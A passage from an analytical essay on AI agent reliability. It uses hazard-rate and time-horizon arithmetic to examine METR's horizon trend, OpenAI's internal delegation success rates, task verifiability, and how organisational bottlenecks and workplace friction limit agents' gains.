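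The measure can rise even as an agent makes fewer errors, a weakness that is easiest to see on pass-or-fail tasks. If an agent passes a task with probability *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). They add up to 1 − *p*, so the error-incoherence, which is the variance's share of that total, is *p*. An agent that improves from a 50% to a 90% pass rate makes a fifth as many errors, and its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09, but its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90%. A high score therefore means that most of the remaining error comes from variance, not that the agent makes many errors.

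Task difficulty also complicates the result on reasoning length. Rabanser and colleagues saw Gemini and many Claude models take more actions on harder tasks, so a long run may reflect a hard problem. On a pass-or-fail task, greater difficulty lowers *p*, which should lower error-incoherence, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the rise. But the few errors on easy, short tasks may come from trick questions or wrong answer keys, which produce the same failure every time. Longer runs would then look incoherent by comparison.

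The distinction between consistent and varying errors does not exactly match the one between friction and missing information. Friction can cause a consistent error, as when an agent always clicks slightly to the left of a button, and missing information can cause a varying error, as when an agent lacks a customer's address and guesses a new one each time.

### Obstacles that no model controls

Better models would remove only part of the friction if the rest lies in the organisations around them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree with optimists that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than how quickly models improve.

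Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Suppose discovery takes three years and trials take seven. If AI cut discovery to a month, a new drug would still take just over seven years. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask which parts of testing could safely be made faster, for instance with computer simulations. They criticise both people who ignore such bottlenecks and people who defend them as they are.

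Narayanan and Kapoor set out a fuller version of this view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on how slowly AI spreads where mistakes are dangerous. One of their cases is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. After such experiences, hospitals have good reason to test the next tool slowly, however capable it is.

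The argument is about society as a whole, but it also applies to a single job. Suppose an agent's own mistakes ruin a task at a rate of *a* per hour, and outside obstacles, such as a manager who never approves a login, ruin it at a rate of *b*. The 50% horizon is then

$$T_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{a+b}.$$

If both rates are 0.05, the horizon is 6.9 hours. If the agent stops making mistakes, the horizon rises only to 13.9 hours. After that, the agent can lengthen it only by learning to get around the outside obstacles.

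Agents can work around obstacles in some cases, as their good results with faulty tools show. An agent that finds a dead link can search for another page, but it cannot approve its own request for access, and a company would not want it to.

### Why users may see no improvement

Even when a new agent really is more reliable, the people who use it may not notice. With a constant hazard rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of completing a task of *t* hours is

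$$S = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

An agent with a hazard of 0.1 per hour completes a four-hour task 67% of the time. Its successor has half the hazard, so its user starts giving it eight-hour tasks:

| Agent | Hazard per hour | Four-hour task | Eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.1 | 67% | 45% |
| New | 0.05 | 82% | 67% |

The user still sees 67% of tasks succeed. In a 40-hour week of delegated work, the old agent failed an average of 3.3 out of ten four-hour tasks, and the new one fails an average of 1.65 out of five eight-hour tasks. In both cases, the failed tasks add up to 13.2 hours of work.

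METR's curve gives the same result, because success on it depends only on the ratio of task length to the agent's horizon. If both double, the success rate stays the same. If tasks lengthen faster than horizons, a better agent fails more often. If the hazard falls by only a third while tasks double in length, success drops from 67% to 59%.

People probably hand over longer tasks as they come to trust an agent, so a user's impression that agents are "still unreliable" is poor evidence about whether friction is shrinking. A company could measure the change by giving each new agent the same set of old tasks.

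### Do error rates fall as fast as delegated tasks lengthen?

The best available evidence comes from AI companies' measurements of how their own researchers use agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If so, error rates at OpenAI have fallen faster than tasks have lengthened, and users should be seeing an improvement.

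OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave more detail in November. Agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). METR's chart might lead one to expect a much higher rate, since an agent with a time horizon of a working week should usually complete tasks this short.

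In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted models' scores on Epoch AI's index of general ability into METR-style horizons and compared them with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also estimated the best model's horizon in September at 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's internal horizon was about 12 minutes. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

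Part of this gap may arise because METR mostly times newcomers to a task, while OpenAI's figures concern researchers doing their own work. If newcomers need 5 to 18 times as long, as METR's contractors did, a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes would take a newcomer between one and nearly four hours. That would shrink a 33-fold gap to roughly two- to sevenfold.

Impossible tasks could account for more of it. Benchmark designers try to remove these, but a researcher may unknowingly delegate one. The results also suggest this explanation. A success rate of 46% on two- to four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours, about ten times the 80% horizon. On METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is only four to six times the 80% horizon. Models must therefore be failing many of the short tasks at OpenAI for reasons that have little to do with length, such as missing information.

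OpenAI's success rates seem to be rising, but from a much lower level than the horizons suggest and perhaps more slowly. The company's researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices may change as the models improve. A fixed set of real tasks would avoid that problem.

### Do gains carry over to work that nobody can check automatically?

Much of the progress of 2025 and 2026 came from reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can score each attempt. Programs can score work in mathematics and coding, as the machine-checked proofs of 2026 show, but they can't score the choice of a research direction in the same way, because its value may take years to become clear.

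Automatic checks also expose an agent's slips while it works, so it can repair them. The same agent could therefore seem reliable at programming and hopeless at planning an event, even if it slips equally often in both.

METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

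Kapoor and colleagues describe the difference between checkable and open-ended work as a "growing chasm". Their evidence, which includes the two AI research projects whose results the original authors rejected, shows that a gap exists but is weaker evidence that it is growing. Neither a score of zero useful designs nor two rejected projects can show a trend. Agents have improved on the less tidy work that researchers have tracked over time. They gained at a similar rate on METR's messier and cleaner tasks, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen.

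Agents can also fail at tasks that are easy to check. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that in OpenAI's November data, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding jobs on inference, the process of running a finished model. Programmers can usually test inference code for both speed and correctness, so a lack of skill or of knowledge about OpenAI's systems may explain those failures better than a lack of ways to check the work.

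Poor judgement is also different from friction. If a model designs a useless test without making any slips, removing small obstacles will not improve the design. As slips become rarer, poor judgement will cause a larger share of the remaining failures, so agents could keep disappointing their users even as friction shrinks.

### How much friction will the environment shed?

METR observed no bottlenecks at Anthropic, but an AI company is an unusually easy place for agents to work. It writes much of its own software and has both the staff and a strong reason to fix broken tools quickly. Some of its researchers may also have far larger budgets than most employees elsewhere. Udinmwen reports that leading researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

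Other workplaces will change more slowly. Even Waymo's cars kept requesting help as often per mile while their collisions became rarer. In offices, companies can replace forms with commands built for agents, and capable coding agents can write much of that software, which should lower its cost. But someone still has to approve the change, and the other company in a transaction may have no reason to change its own system.

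New friction will also replace some of the old. Rabanser and colleagues note that companies move their databases, alter data formats and update the tools that agents use. A fault that an agent handled last month can therefore return in another form. Some obstacles, such as identity checks, may become stricter as agents become more common.

Nobody has measured how quickly outside obstacles are disappearing across ordinary workplaces, but the horizon formula shows why the speed matters. Suppose an agent's own mistakes and outside obstacles each cause tasks to fail at a rate of 0.05 per hour, and that each year the agent's rate falls by 90% and the outside rate by 10%. The 50% horizon doubles in the first year, from 6.9 to 13.9 hours. In the second year it rises by only about a fifth, to 16.9 hours, because outside obstacles cause almost all the remaining failures.
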